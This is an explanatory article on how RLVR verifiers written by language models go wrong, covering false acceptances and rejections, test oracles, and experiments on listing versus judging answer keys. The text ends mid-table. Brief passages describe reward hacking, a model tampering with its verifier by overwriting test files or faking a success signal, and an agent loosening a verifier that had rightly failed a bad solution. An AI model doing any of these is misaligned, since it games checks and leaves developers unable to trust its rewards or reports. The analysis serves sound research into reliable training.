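# Can a language model write a correct verifier? The evidence, and what follows for training on verifiable rewards

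## What a verifier is and how it can be wrong

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models using a program, called a verifier, that determines which outputs earn a reward. The verifier takes a candidate solution to a task and returns pass or fail. For a mathematics problem, it may compare the model's final answer with a stored one, and for a programming problem, it may run the model's code on test inputs. Developers first applied RLVR mainly to mathematics and code. As they extend it to more kinds of task, they increasingly have language models write the verifiers.

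The term comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for the later training stages of an open language model. The recipe keeps the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback but uses a verification function, instead of a learned "reward model", to score the outputs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, credits the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making the approach popular.

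### The training loop

*ReSyn* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) describes the training loop in its simplest form. The training system draws a question, the model writes several candidate solutions, and the verifier gives each one a 1 or a 0. The system then updates the model's parameters to make the solutions that scored 1 more likely and the others less likely. Over many rounds, the model shifts towards whatever the verifier passes.

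The update usually compares the candidates within a group. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, a candidate's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update raises the probability of candidates with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. If every candidate earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

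A deterministic verifier can still accept an incorrect solution or reject a correct one. If the program has a mistake in it, it will return the same wrong verdict every time. A common argument for RLVR is that a deterministic program computes the reward, so there is no flawed reward model to exploit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this as the method's main advantage. The guide acknowledges that an incorrect solution can pass, but does not mention that a correct one can fail.

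### What verifiers look like and who writes them

The simplest verifier is an answer key, a stored answer with a rule for comparing it to the model's. The comparison can go wrong even when only one answer is right. Gupta and Joshi point out that 1/2 and 0.5 are equal, but a program that matches strings of characters may treat them as different. When a task has several valid answers, the key has to list them all, which is a reason He and colleagues give for pairing each question with a checking program instead.

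For code, the verifier is usually a test suite, which is a set of inputs with the expected output for each. The source of those expected outputs is called the test oracle. A suite with a wrong expected output will reject correct programs, and a suite that is missing an input may accept a faulty one.

A checking program tests whether a candidate has the properties that the task requires. *RLVE* (2025), a collection of such programs for training, has a Sudoku verifier that checks the filled grid against the rules of the puzzle rather than against one stored solution, because a puzzle may have many. In *Agent World Model* (2026), the tasks involve changes to a database, and the program compares the database before and after the agent works. A language model then reads the findings and assigns the reward, so the program is only part of the verifier.

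The distinction between an answer key and a checking program is not always clear. In one ReSyn task, the model must find the lowest total along any path across a grid of numbers. The verifier solves the puzzle itself and compares the model's number with the result, so in effect it computes an answer key on demand.

The most rigorous form is a formal specification, which states the requirement in a logical language such as Lean. A proof checker can then confirm that the candidate meets it. Gupta and Joshi note that Lean's proof checker certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. It does not check whether the statement, which somebody had to write, captures the intended problem.

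A person may write the verifier, as with the small sets of hand-built puzzle environments that preceded ReSyn, or a model may write it. In ReSyn, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 wrote both the generators that produce the puzzles and the programs that check the answers, and 418 of these environments passed filtering. *Agent-World* (2026), a different project from *Agent World Model*, has a model write an answer key and a scoring rubric for each task. It keeps the task only if an agent then reaches a consistent answer in at least two of five attempts.

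*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an agent that writes a task together with a solution function and a verification function. If the solution fails the verification, the agent modifies either function until the solution passes. This makes the two functions agree but doesn't guarantee that either is correct, because the agent can loosen a verifier that had rightly failed a bad solution.

Many verifiers combine human and model work. A model may write tests from a person's description of what a function should do, or it may choose the test inputs while a human-written reference solution produces the expected outputs.

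### Two kinds of error

A task's acceptable set is the set of solutions it permits, and a verifier's acceptance region is the set of solutions it passes. A verifier is correct when the two are equal. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, measure a verifier by how closely its acceptance region matches the acceptable set.

A verifier makes a false rejection when it fails a valid solution and a false acceptance when it passes an invalid one. Whether a verdict is wrong depends on what the task requires, which is sometimes debatable. For example, the grid-path verifier printed in ReSyn reads an answer only if there is nothing but digits between two tags, so it would fail a reply with a stray space beside the right number. That verdict is correct if the exact format is part of the task, but a false rejection if the format is only a convenience for the program.

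Two rates describe a verifier's accuracy. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of valid solutions that it accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of invalid solutions that it rejects. Either one is trivial to maximise alone, since a program that passes everything has a TPR of 100% and a program that fails everything has a TNR of 100%. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, a benchmark of verifiers written by AI agents, therefore combine them into a normalised balanced accuracy:

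normalised balanced accuracy = TPR + TNR − 100, with both rates in percent.

A perfect verifier scores 100, a verifier that always returns the same verdict scores 0, and one that gets every verdict backwards scores −100. Yin and colleagues compute the rates for each task and then average over tasks, so that a task with many test cases counts no more than a task with few. A verifier that crashes or runs out of time on a case gets no credit for that case. In training, He and colleagues give a crash a reward of 0, so a crash on a valid solution becomes a false rejection.

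Gupta and Joshi call the same quantity the Youden index and use a scale with a maximum of 1. On that scale, it is the difference in average reward between valid and invalid solutions, which is what the model has to learn from. A valid solution receives an average reward equal to the TPR, and an invalid solution receives an average of 1 − TNR, so the difference is TPR + TNR − 1. When it is zero, valid and invalid solutions receive the same average reward.

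This calculation treats errors as random, with every valid solution equally likely to fail and every invalid one equally likely to pass. But a mistake in a program usually affects the same kind of solution each time. A model can learn to produce or avoid that kind of solution, whereas it cannot learn to predict random errors.

### A worked example

In one small programming task, the program receives a list of numbers and a target and must return any two distinct indices whose numbers sum to the target. Suppose the list is [1,2,3,4], the target is 5, and indices start at 0. Of the 12 ordered pairs of distinct indices, 4 are valid: (0,3) and (3,0), which pick out the numbers 1 and 4, and (1,2) and (2,1), which pick out 2 and 3. The table gives the rates of three possible verifiers over the 12 pairs. Its last column gives the rewards each would assign to a group of four sampled answers, (0,3),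 (1,2), (2,1) and (0,1), of which only the last is wrong.

| The verifier passes | TPR | TNR | Normalised balanced accuracy | Rewards for the four samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly (0,3) | 25 | 100 | 25 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| any two distinct indices | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| any pair whose numbers sum to the target | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |

Running one solution and recording its output as the expected answer produces the first of these verifiers. It never passes a wrong answer, so testing it only on wrong answers will reveal no fault. But in a GRPO update, the group's average reward is 0.25, and the advantages are about +1.73 for (0,3) and −0.58 for each of the other three answers, so the update pushes down two valid answers exactly as hard as the invalid one. Under the sum check, the three valid answers each get about +0.58 and the wrong answer gets −1.73. The verifier that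 passes any two distinct indices gives every sample the same reward, so the model learns nothing from this group.

The sum check is wrong because it never tests that the two indices are distinct. With the original target of 5, no pair of indices can expose this mistake, because using one index twice doubles a whole number, and 5 is odd. With a target of 4, the check accepts (1,1), since index 1 holds the number 2, although the task forbids using an index twice. A formal specification could omit the same condition, and a proof checker would then certify programs that return (1,1).

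The rates also depend on which candidates are counted. Adding the four pairs that repeat an index to the pool for target 5 raises the TNR of the verifier that passes any two distinct indices from 0 to 33, because the same verifier now rejects 4 of 12 invalid answers. Most programming tasks have an unlimited number of possible solutions, so a measured TPR or TNR is an estimate from a chosen sample. Yin and colleagues try to make their sample a demanding test of both rates by including the reference solution, alternative valid solutions, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attacks.

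### From authoring error to trained behaviour

Much of the research on faulty rewards starts from a verifier that already exists. Some researchers study whether a model can reward hack, which means exploiting a flaw in the verifier it is training on to get reward without doing the task. Others study reward noise and treat the verifier's error rates as parameters. For example, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model the verifier as a noisy channel with one rate for false acceptances and another for false rejections, and use those rates to derive corrections to the training update.

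Chen and colleagues ask whether a language model can write a correct verifier. They conclude that it mostly cannot when it writes the verifier in a single pass, without extended reasoning or execution, unless the task supplies a compact rule that the model can restate.

An authoring error, meaning a mismatch between the acceptance region and the acceptable set, becomes a reward error only when the model in training produces a solution on which the two disagree. Chen and colleagues call the result starvation when a valid solution goes unrewarded and pollution when an invalid one is rewarded. They also distinguish the share of solutions that the verifier misjudges from the share of the model's outputs that it misjudges, and the two shares can differ widely. The verifier that passes only (0,3) rejects three of the four valid answers, but if nine in ten of a model's valid answers are (0,3), only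 one in ten of its valid answers goes unrewarded.

A reward error affects the model through the training update, and the size of the effect depends on the algorithm, the length of training and the model. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that how often an error occurs matters less than whether the model can find and reproduce it. The training curve will not reveal the error, because the same verifier determines which answers count as correct.

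Evidence about one link in this chain is therefore weak evidence about the next. A low TPR on a set of test cases shows that the author made mistakes, but not whether a model trained on that verifier would be noticeably worse. If a trained model performs poorly, the cause may be something other than its verifier.

Tampering is a different problem from authoring error. Even when a verifier is correct as written, the model's code can tamper with it if it has access, by overwriting the test file or ending the test run early with a false signal of success. Gupta and Joshi identify four places where errors enter the loop: the reference answers, the extraction of an answer from the model's response, the checker itself, and access that lets the model alter the verifier or its surroundings. Authoring errors arise in the first three, and tampering depends on the fourth. Running the verifier where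 the model's code cannot reach it would stop the tampering, but it would not fix a verifier that passes only (0,3), which withholds reward from valid answers even if the model never tries to exploit it.

The border between the two is not perfectly sharp. Yin and colleagues include solutions that interfere with the verification among the attacks in their benchmark, and passing one of these is a false acceptance like any other. If these count, whoever writes the verifier also has to make it resist interference.

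## Theory: why solving, judging and writing a checker are different tasks

One reason to expect language models to write good verifiers is that checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Wei calls this the asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Solving a Sudoku means trying many candidates against the constraints, while checking a filled grid is trivial. A team of engineers may need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly tell whether the site works.

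Wei also gives exceptions. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

Wei concludes from the asymmetry that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and calls this the "verifier's law". A task is verifiable if people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, their results closely match the solution's quality, and the check can rank solutions. Wei expects AI to solve any solvable problem with all five properties within a few years.

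### Evidence that judging can be easier than solving

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that a model can learn to verify answers that it cannot generate. They study a reward model that scores a response y to a prompt x by how much training has changed the response's probability:

r(x, y) = β [ln π(y|x) − ln π_ref(y|x)]

Here π is the trained language model, π_ref is a reference model, usually the same model before training, and β is a positive constant. The reward model counts as a verifier if it scores every correct response above every incorrect one by at least a margin δ. Training only has to raise the probability of each correct response, relative to the incorrect ones, by a factor of exp(δ/β). This is because the score depends only on the ratio of a response's probability under π to its probability under π_ref. Suppose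 the reference model produces a correct response once in a billion attempts, and exp(δ/β) is 100. The trained model can then rank every correct response above every incorrect one and still produce a correct response at most once in ten million attempts.

Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. They trained a small language model, Pythia-1B, to distinguish vertex orderings that form such a cycle from those that do not. On new graphs, the reward model ranked the correct ordering higher 99.3% of the time. The same model generated no correct cycles, even for the graphs in its training set.

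*Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking the individual steps of difficult mathematical solutions, provides evidence from more capable models. Three models each checked their own solutions. According to human annotators, all three judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A model that approved every step would get the same score on both measures, so most of the steps that each model rejected were in fact wrong.

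The advantage varies with the type of problem. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models verify answers to logic and math problems more easily than answers to factual recall questions.

### What an author has to do

In all of this work, someone had already decided what counts as correct. Razin and colleagues begin their proof with a function that assigns each prompt its set of correct responses. Wei suggests making a task easier to verify by "front-loading" some of the work, for instance by obtaining an answer key or tests with ample coverage. Whoever writes the checker has to produce that key or those tests, and the asymmetry between solving and verifying does not show that this is easy.

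A solver needs to find only one acceptable answer. A judge has to decide whether one given candidate is acceptable. Whoever writes a checker has to make it give the right verdict on every candidate a solver might submit. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that verification takes little work only after the specification exists.

Wei's example of naming a Dutch soccer player shows the difference. A solver needs one name, and a judge can look up whichever name the solver gives. Wei says that a list of famous Dutch players would help but would still leave work to do in many cases. A verifier that used only the list would reject every Dutch player not famous enough to be on it.

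A developer can avoid writing a checker by having a language model judge each answer during training. Judging is easier, but the developer gives up the fixed program that made verifiable rewards attractive.

Writing a checker is sometimes easy, because a short rule can cover an unlimited number of cases. A Sudoku verifier only has to check that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the printed clues are unchanged. Whoever writes it has to remember both conditions, because without the second the verifier would accept the same completed grid as a solution to every puzzle.

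### Two worked examples

Sorting has a rule that is almost as short. The task is to return the numbers in a list in ascending order, and the input is [3,1,2]. An author might first check that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it, but the empty list passes this check. Requiring the output to be as long as the input excludes the empty list but still allows [0,0,0]. The verifier must also check that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. It is then correct, because a given collection of numbers has only one ascending order.

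Even the last condition is easy to get slightly wrong. A program that checks which values occur but not how often would accept [1,1,2] for the input [2,1,2].

All of these versions accept the correct answer, so testing them on a reference solution would not show which are faulty. Anyone shown [0,0,0] as the sorted form of [3,1,2] would know it was wrong. Someone writing the checker has to exclude it without having seen it, either by thinking of it or by stating a condition that happens to rule it out.

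Developers of verifiers for harder problems try to prevent the same mistake. The verifiers generated for *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad combinatorics, are meant to reject objects that satisfy local constraints but not the global condition. An audit assisted by a language model then checks whether the code still expresses the same mathematical claim as the original problem.

Fully checking a sorted list takes little computation, but checking that a route is the shortest one takes more. Suppose a network has one-way roads from A to B (length 5), A to C (length 2) and C to B (length 2), and the task is to find the shortest route from A to B. A program can easily confirm that the direct road is a real route by looking it up. But it can't tell from that road alone that the route through C is shorter, with length 4.

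The verifier can find the optimum itself and compare lengths, as the ReSyn verifier for paths across a grid does. The author then has to write a correct solver, and a mistake in the solver becomes a mistake in the verifier.

Alternatively, the solver can supply a certificate, extra information that makes the answer easy to check. For shortest routes, the certificate can be a number for each place: 0 for A, 2 for C and 4 for B. The verifier checks that no road raises the number by more than the road's length. If none does, every route from A to B has a length of at least 4, because the number has to rise from 0 to 4. A route of length 4 is therefore the shortest. A wrong certificate can't get a longer route accepted, because the verifier checks every road. However, the task has to ask for a certificate, or the verifier will reject correct routes submitted without one.

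Some answers have no known short certificate. A proposed Hamiltonian cycle is easy to check, but nobody knows whether every graph without one has a short proof of that fact. Every graph in the experiment by Razin and colleagues had at least one Hamiltonian cycle, so the reward model never had to assess a claim that there was none.

Sometimes a developer can change the task instead. Wei mentions the problem of finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons. A program can check that the 11 hexagons fit and measure the outer one, but this does not show that no smaller hexagon would work. If the reward increases as the outer hexagon shrinks, the verifier can score an answer without being given the optimal size.

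### The test-oracle problem

For decades, software engineers have faced the same problem as someone writing a checker. To test a program, they need a source of correct outputs, which William Howden called a "test oracle" in 1978. In 1982, Elaine Weyuker called a program "non-testable" if it has no oracle or if determining the correct output is too difficult in practice.

Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, surveyed 694 publications on the subject and concluded that researchers had paid much less attention to automating the oracle, and made less progress on it, than on other parts of testing, such as generating inputs. Generating more inputs does not help a tester who does not know what the program should return for them.

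Barr and colleagues define soundness and completeness by comparing an oracle with a "ground truth" that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. A sound verifier therefore makes no false acceptances, and a complete one makes no false rejections. They note that oracles cannot in general be both, and that the ground truth is unknown in all but the most trivial cases. No method can therefore produce a correct oracle for every task, but particular tasks can still have one, such as the final sorting check.

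Testers often make do with a partial oracle, which gives a verdict in only some cases. One type checks a known relation between outputs. For example, shuffling the input to a sorting program should not change the output. A program that violates this relation is faulty, but a faulty program can also satisfy it, for instance by always returning the empty list. Another type detects only obvious failures such as crashes. An earlier version of the program can also serve as an oracle, although it may contain mistakes.

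A partial oracle is useful to a tester, who can leave open the cases it cannot decide, but a training verifier has to return pass or fail for every candidate. If it passes the undecided candidates, it will accept some that are wrong, and if it fails them, it will reject some that are correct.

### Undecidability and ambiguity

In a programming task, the candidate is a program, and a correct verifier must determine whether that program behaves properly on every input. No algorithm can do this for all programs, even when the task is trivial. Suppose the task is to return 0 for any input. Take any program P that needs no input, and write a second program that runs P, discards the result and returns 0. The second program is a valid solution exactly when P stops. A verifier that was correct for every candidate could therefore determine whether any given P stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible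 in 1936. For the same reason, no algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent, that is, give the same output for every input.

This result does not apply to tasks whose answer is a number, a grid or a route. It also does not apply if the task has a time limit and a finite set of inputs, because a verifier could run the candidate on all of them. That is often impractical. For example, a function of two 64-bit integers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs.

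A verifier can also require a proof of correctness and reject any program without one. This prevents false acceptances if the formal requirement is right, but it also rejects valid programs whose proofs nobody has found. Such proofs are hard to find in practice. In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), only 31.0% of the specifications that passed every test-based check were proved equivalent. According to the paper, harder proofs lead to underestimates of quality, so many of the other 69% may be equivalent but unproven.

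Most verifiers for code run only a finite set of tests. Two programs can pass even the strengthened tests of HumanEval+, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues use as their reference for correct code, and still not be equivalent.

A requirement written in prose may also be ambiguous, so that it does not define a single set of acceptable outputs. An instruction to sort records by date, for example, leaves open whether records with the same date must keep their original order. A verifier that allows either order makes false acceptances if the original order was required, and one that requires the original order makes false rejections if it was optional. More computation cannot resolve this, because the answer depends on what the person who set the task wanted.

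*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) advises users to state the intended behaviour formally to reduce ambiguity. VeriFast, a tool for proving properties of programs, accepted 24.6% of outputs when models worked from natural-language descriptions and 39.9% when they had the most complete input. Ambiguity may explain only part of this difference, because the fuller input also gave the models more guidance.

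When a task leaves out a condition, the solver and the verifier's author each have to guess it. A pass may then mean only that they made the same guess, which is more likely if one model plays both roles. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* reports that models acting as judges have a related bias toward accepting solutions that resemble their own. Telling both the solver and the verifier's author the missing condition stops the ambiguity from preventing a correct verifier.

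### Why omissions are hard to rule out

An author's mistakes would matter less if a reviewer could reliably find them. Chen and colleagues argue that a reviewer can find wrong entries in an answer key but cannot be sure that it includes every valid answer.

One of their tasks asks for a number between 1 and 100 whose two digits differ by exactly 2. There are 15 valid answers. Suppose a key lists 14 of them and leaves out 20. The argument assumes a reviewer with perfect judgement, who can tell whether any number they consider is valid. The reviewer can find any wrong entry with 14 checks, one for each listed number. To find the missing answer, they have to think of checking 20. If they check the other 85 unlisted numbers but not 20, they get the same results as they would if 20 were invalid, so they cannot tell whether the key is complete.

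The argument assumes that the reviewer learns only by asking about candidates they can name, and that they cannot ask about every unlisted candidate. The second assumption is artificial in this example, because a program could check all 100 numbers instantly. It is realistic when the candidates are programs or free text, because the number of possible candidates is unlimited.

The argument also assumes that the reviewer has no independent information about the size or coverage of the acceptable set. If the reviewer knew that there were 15 valid answers, they would know that one was missing, though not which one. If the key had 15 different valid entries, the count would prove it complete. A coverage certificate might show that the key lacks an answer in the twenties, which would leave only nine numbers to try. Chen and colleagues point out that detecting an omission does not repair it, and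 that such certificates are unavailable when the author is still trying to work out the acceptable set.

The conclusion is about certainty, and it applies to human reviewers as well as models. A reviewer may well think of 20, and may also be able to reason about a rule instead of asking about candidates one at a time. For example, the argument that the final sorting check is correct covers every list at once.

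Review can even make an answer key's errors more one-sided. If reviewers only delete wrong entries, each round can reduce false acceptances but cannot restore missing answers.

The form of the verifier determines which errors are hard to see. A missing entry in an answer key causes false rejections, whereas a missing test in a test suite causes false acceptances. A reviewer can at least read and challenge a test with a wrong expected output. Chen and colleagues do not extend their claim about hidden omissions to test suites.

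### What a pass means depends on the solver

Even if a verifier's error rates are known, they do not determine how many of the solutions it passes are correct. That also depends on how often the solver is right. If b is the share of attempts that are valid, and all rates are fractions, then

share of passed solutions that are correct = b × TPR / [b × TPR + (1 − b) × (1 − TNR)].

The table shows this formula's results for 10,000 attempts and a verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and a false acceptance rate (1 − TNR) of 0.1.

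| Share of attempts that are valid | Valid solutions passed | Invalid solutions passed | Share of passed solutions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |

With a solver that is right 1% of the time, eleven of every twelve rewarded solutions are wrong. Raising the share of correct ones back to 90% would require cutting the false acceptance rate from 10% to about 0.1%. This matters most when developers use a verifier to select training examples, because the wrong solutions it accepts become training data. In reinforcement learning, correct solutions still earn 0.8 more reward on average than wrong ones in every row of the table, even though most rewards on hard tasks go to wrong solutions.

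The same effect makes it harder to compare judging with authoring. Chen and colleagues test judges on a balanced mix of valid and invalid candidates. An author who lists answers to an open-ended question chooses from candidates that are mostly invalid, so the same rate of mistakes would produce a much less accurate list.

False rejections have a much smaller effect on the share of passed solutions that are correct. If half of all attempts are valid and the TPR falls from 0.9 to 0.45, that share only drops from 90% to 82%, even though 55% of valid solutions now go unrewarded. A developer who inspects only the solutions that passed could easily miss the problem. Yin and colleagues find that agent-written verifiers are less reliable at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones, so an inspection would need to catch this kind of error.

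The false acceptance rate can also change during training, because it depends on which invalid solutions the solver produces. A sorting verifier that checks only order and length might rarely accept a wrong answer at first, if the solver's usual error is to leave two numbers out of order. But if the solver learns to return a list of zeros of the right length, the verifier will accept every wrong answer.

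## Experiments in which every correct answer is known

Chen and colleagues compared writing an answer key with applying one, using tasks small enough for a program to find every correct answer. In each of 240 items, a model receives 15 English words and one of four rules: the word contains a double letter, has at least eight letters, contains "th", or ends in "s". The program's list serves as the reference, so no valid answer can be missing from it, and no language model has to grade the results.

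Each model does the task in two ways. When listing, it writes out all the words that satisfy the rule in one reply, which amounts to writing an answer key. When judging, it sees one word at a time and answers yes or no. In the main experiments, the models answer without reasoning first and always choose the most probable next token.

Chen and colleagues score both with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's chosen words that satisfy the rule. Recall is the share of rule-satisfying words that the model chose, so an answer key's recall is its TPR.

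F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 5 of the 15 words satisfy the rule, and the model lists 4 words, of which 3 are right. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6, and its F1 is 0.67. Only a list that matches the acceptable set exactly has an F1 of 1. When the model judges words instead of listing them, the words it says yes to are scored as its list.

### Listing and judging

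The main comparison uses Qwen2.5, a family of open models, at four sizes from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters (3B to 72B). From the smallest model to the largest, the listing score rose from 0.26 to 0.48 and the judging score rose from 0.60 to 0.77. The gap was 0.34 at 3B, 0.25 at 7B, and 0.29 at both 14B and 72B, so listing improved with size but still scored well below judging. Judging also scored higher than listing in every other open model that Chen and colleagues tried on this task, by between 0.04 (Mistral-7B) and 0.34 (Phi-4).

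The listing scores are very low. On average, about 4.9 of the 15 words satisfy the rule, so a model that copied out the whole list would score about 0.49, as good as the 72B model. The 7B model judged 73.5% of words correctly, only somewhat better than the 67% or so it would have got by answering no every time. Part of the difficulty is probably spelling, since language models process text in chunks that often span several letters. The 72B model's listing score was 0.73 for the rule about length but only 0.32 for words ending in "s".

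A version with whole numbers avoids the spelling problem. The four rules are that the number is even, divisible by 3, greater than 50, or prime. The 7B and 72B models judged every number correctly, but their listing scores were 0.70 and 0.79. Since both models can apply the rules, their mistakes must arise in producing the lists. The number lists are therefore better evidence than the word lists that listing is a separate difficulty.

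The third task uses WordNet, a database that groups English words that share a meaning. The model sees a definition and an example sentence, and has to name every word with that meaning without a list to choose from. When judging, it decides whether a given word can have the meaning. The wrong candidates are related words, such as antonyms or words for a broader category.

| Qwen2.5 model | Words: listing | Words: judging | Numbers: listing | Numbers: judging | Synonyms: listing | Synonyms: judging |
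|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 7B | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 14B | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| 72B | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.79 |

The synonym results look the most dramatic but are the least reliable, because WordNet omits some real synonyms. Listing one of these counts as a mistake and lowers the model's precision. The omissions rarely affect judging, because the valid candidates all come from WordNet and the missing synonyms seldom appear among the wrong ones. The gap between listing and judging can therefore look larger than it is.

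In one of the paper's examples, WordNet has three words for "something that serves as a model or a basis for making copies": "archetype", "original" and "pilot". The 14B model listed the first two but left out "pilot". It also listed "master", "prototype" and "template", which counted as wrong, although many English speakers would accept them.

Recall is a safer measure because a synonym missing from WordNet cannot raise it. Recall rose from 0.23 at 3B to 0.58 at 72B, while measured precision stayed between 0.13 and 0.22. Larger models found more of the listed synonyms, which the flat F1 scores don't show. Chen and colleagues therefore base their comparison on the words and numbers and treat the synonyms as supporting evidence.

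### Writing the rule instead of the list

In the most informative control, Chen and colleagues kept the same word lists and rules but asked each model for a Python function that returns True exactly when a word satisfies the rule. They ran each function on the 15 words and scored the words it accepted. Every function ran without errors, and the F1 was 0.999 for the 3B model, 0.978 for the 7B model and 0.999 for the 14B model. The 3B model therefore wrote an almost perfect verifier for the same task on which it scored 0.26 when it listed the words itself.

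The listing results show that a model may write a poor answer key even when it can write a good checking program. They are therefore not evidence that models are bad at writing checking programs, and a developer with an exact rule should ask for the program rather than the answer key.

The control is also easier than the 240 items suggest. Each request for a function contains one of only four rules and leaves out the list, so a model that always chooses the most probable next token should write only four different functions. The scores show that these functions work on many lists, but not that the models could write functions for many kinds of rule.

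The prompt also stated the rule, so the models only had to translate it. In most real tasks, whoever writes the verifier has to work out the rule from a description and perhaps some examples. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the models could infer a rule from examples alone. When they had models write test suites from descriptions of programming tasks, the suites were much less accurate, as the next section explains.

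### Output format, wording and instruction tuning

Some of the errors in listing come from the format of the reply. To write a list, a model has to copy words correctly, avoid repeating them and decide when to stop. Chen and colleagues removed most of these demands by having the model fill in a form with "true" or "false" beside each of the 15 words. The score rose from 0.21 to 0.30 at 3B, from 0.34 to 0.36 at 7B and from 0.40 to 0.53 at 14B, still well below the scores for judging. Only the smallest model had serious trouble copying, and 42% of the words it listed were not among the 15 it had seen.

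A similar test that included the 72B model gave a different picture. Here the models wrote yes or no for every word in a single reply:

| Qwen2.5 model | List the words | Label every word in one reply | Judge one word per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| 14B | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 72B | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The 72B model was practically as accurate when it labelled every word in one reply as when it judged the words separately. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models still struggle to write out a set. That may be right, but it also means that a simple change of format removed the largest model's gap. The claim that the gap persists at every size therefore applies to free lists, not to every way of getting an answer key in one reply.

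The wording of the prompt mattered less than whether the model was asked to list or to judge. Chen and colleagues tested the 14B model on the original listing prompt and three rewritten versions, and it scored between 0.46 and 0.57, compared with 0.76 for judging.

They also tested whether instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, was responsible, since it might reward short answers and so lead models to stop a list too early. With the same prompt, the 7B model scored 0.384 before instruction tuning and 0.382 after it. The untuned model listed 8.5 words on average, when about 4.9 were correct, so it did not stop early, and the extra words did not improve its score. This rules out instruction tuning as the main cause for one model at one size.

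### What reasoning changes

Chen and colleagues also tested two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, on the word lists. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.1 scored 0.673 for listing and 0.932 for judging, a gap of 0.259. Opus 4.8 had a gap of 0.080. On the number lists, GPT-5.1 had the smaller gap, at 0.041 compared with 0.140 for Opus 4.8.

When both models were allowed a low level of reasoning on 120 of the word-list items, GPT-5.1's listing score rose to 0.976 and its gap fell to 0.008, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Opus 4.8's listing score rose to 0.964 and its gap fell to 0.035. This is probably because a model that can reason checks the words one at a time before it writes the list, which turns listing into judging.

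This seriously limits the main claim, which covers only models that answer in a single pass. The paper presents single-pass answering as the usual way to produce answer keys, but its experiments do not measure how common it is. A developer who uses a reasoning model to pick valid entries from a short list, under a clear rule, has little reason to expect the errors the open models made.

Other limits make it hard to generalize the size of the gap. The lists are short and artificial, with rules chosen because a program can check them. Most of the models are open models from 2024 and 2025, and all the results come from one team's preprint. Chen and colleagues claim only that the experiments establish that the gap exists and in which direction, and they warn against using the numbers as estimates for more complicated requirements.

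Reasoning may also help less when the problem is longer and the rules take work to interpret. *HyperLogic* (2026), a benchmark from Fudan University and Tencent, contains 195 Chinese logic problems, each with a background of about 3,300 characters and several questions. Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, attempted them at their highest reasoning settings. Depending on the model, 44.6% to 77.6% of the problems had every question answered correctly.

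For each model, 50% to 64% of the errors were either missing valid cases or adding invalid ones. GPT-5.6 Sol made these two errors about equally often, but the other six models missed valid cases 2.4 to 3.6 times as often as they added invalid ones. A language model classified the errors, so the proportions are approximate. The benchmark does not compare finding all the cases with judging one case, so it cannot show the gap that Chen and colleagues measured. It does show that strong reasoning models still miss cases when the problem is hard enough.

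Writing code helped here too, but much less than on the word lists. On 100 harder problems, no model scored above 16% when answering directly. When the models could write and run programs, their scores rose by 17 to 40 points, to between 21% and 56%. A program can search all the cases, but the model first has to translate the text into the right conditions, a step that was trivial on the word lists.

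### Reviewing an answer key

Omissions were not always the more common error in the list experiments, despite the phrase "silent omissions" in the title of Chen and colleagues' paper. A key with more entries than the acceptable set must have more wrong entries than missing ones. In the comparison of the 7B model before and after instruction tuning, the average list was too long in every condition. The synonym lists also had many more wrong entries than missing ones when scored against WordNet, although some of the entries scored as wrong were valid. Omissions are a concern more because they are hard to find than because models make them often.

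Chen and colleagues planted errors in WordNet answer keys to test whether omissions are harder to find in practice, as the argument in the previous section suggests. They added two wrong words to some keys, removed two valid words from others and left the rest unchanged. A model then reviewed each key and named any words to remove or add.

| Reviewer | Planted additions caught | Planted omissions caught | Words wrongly added per unchanged key |
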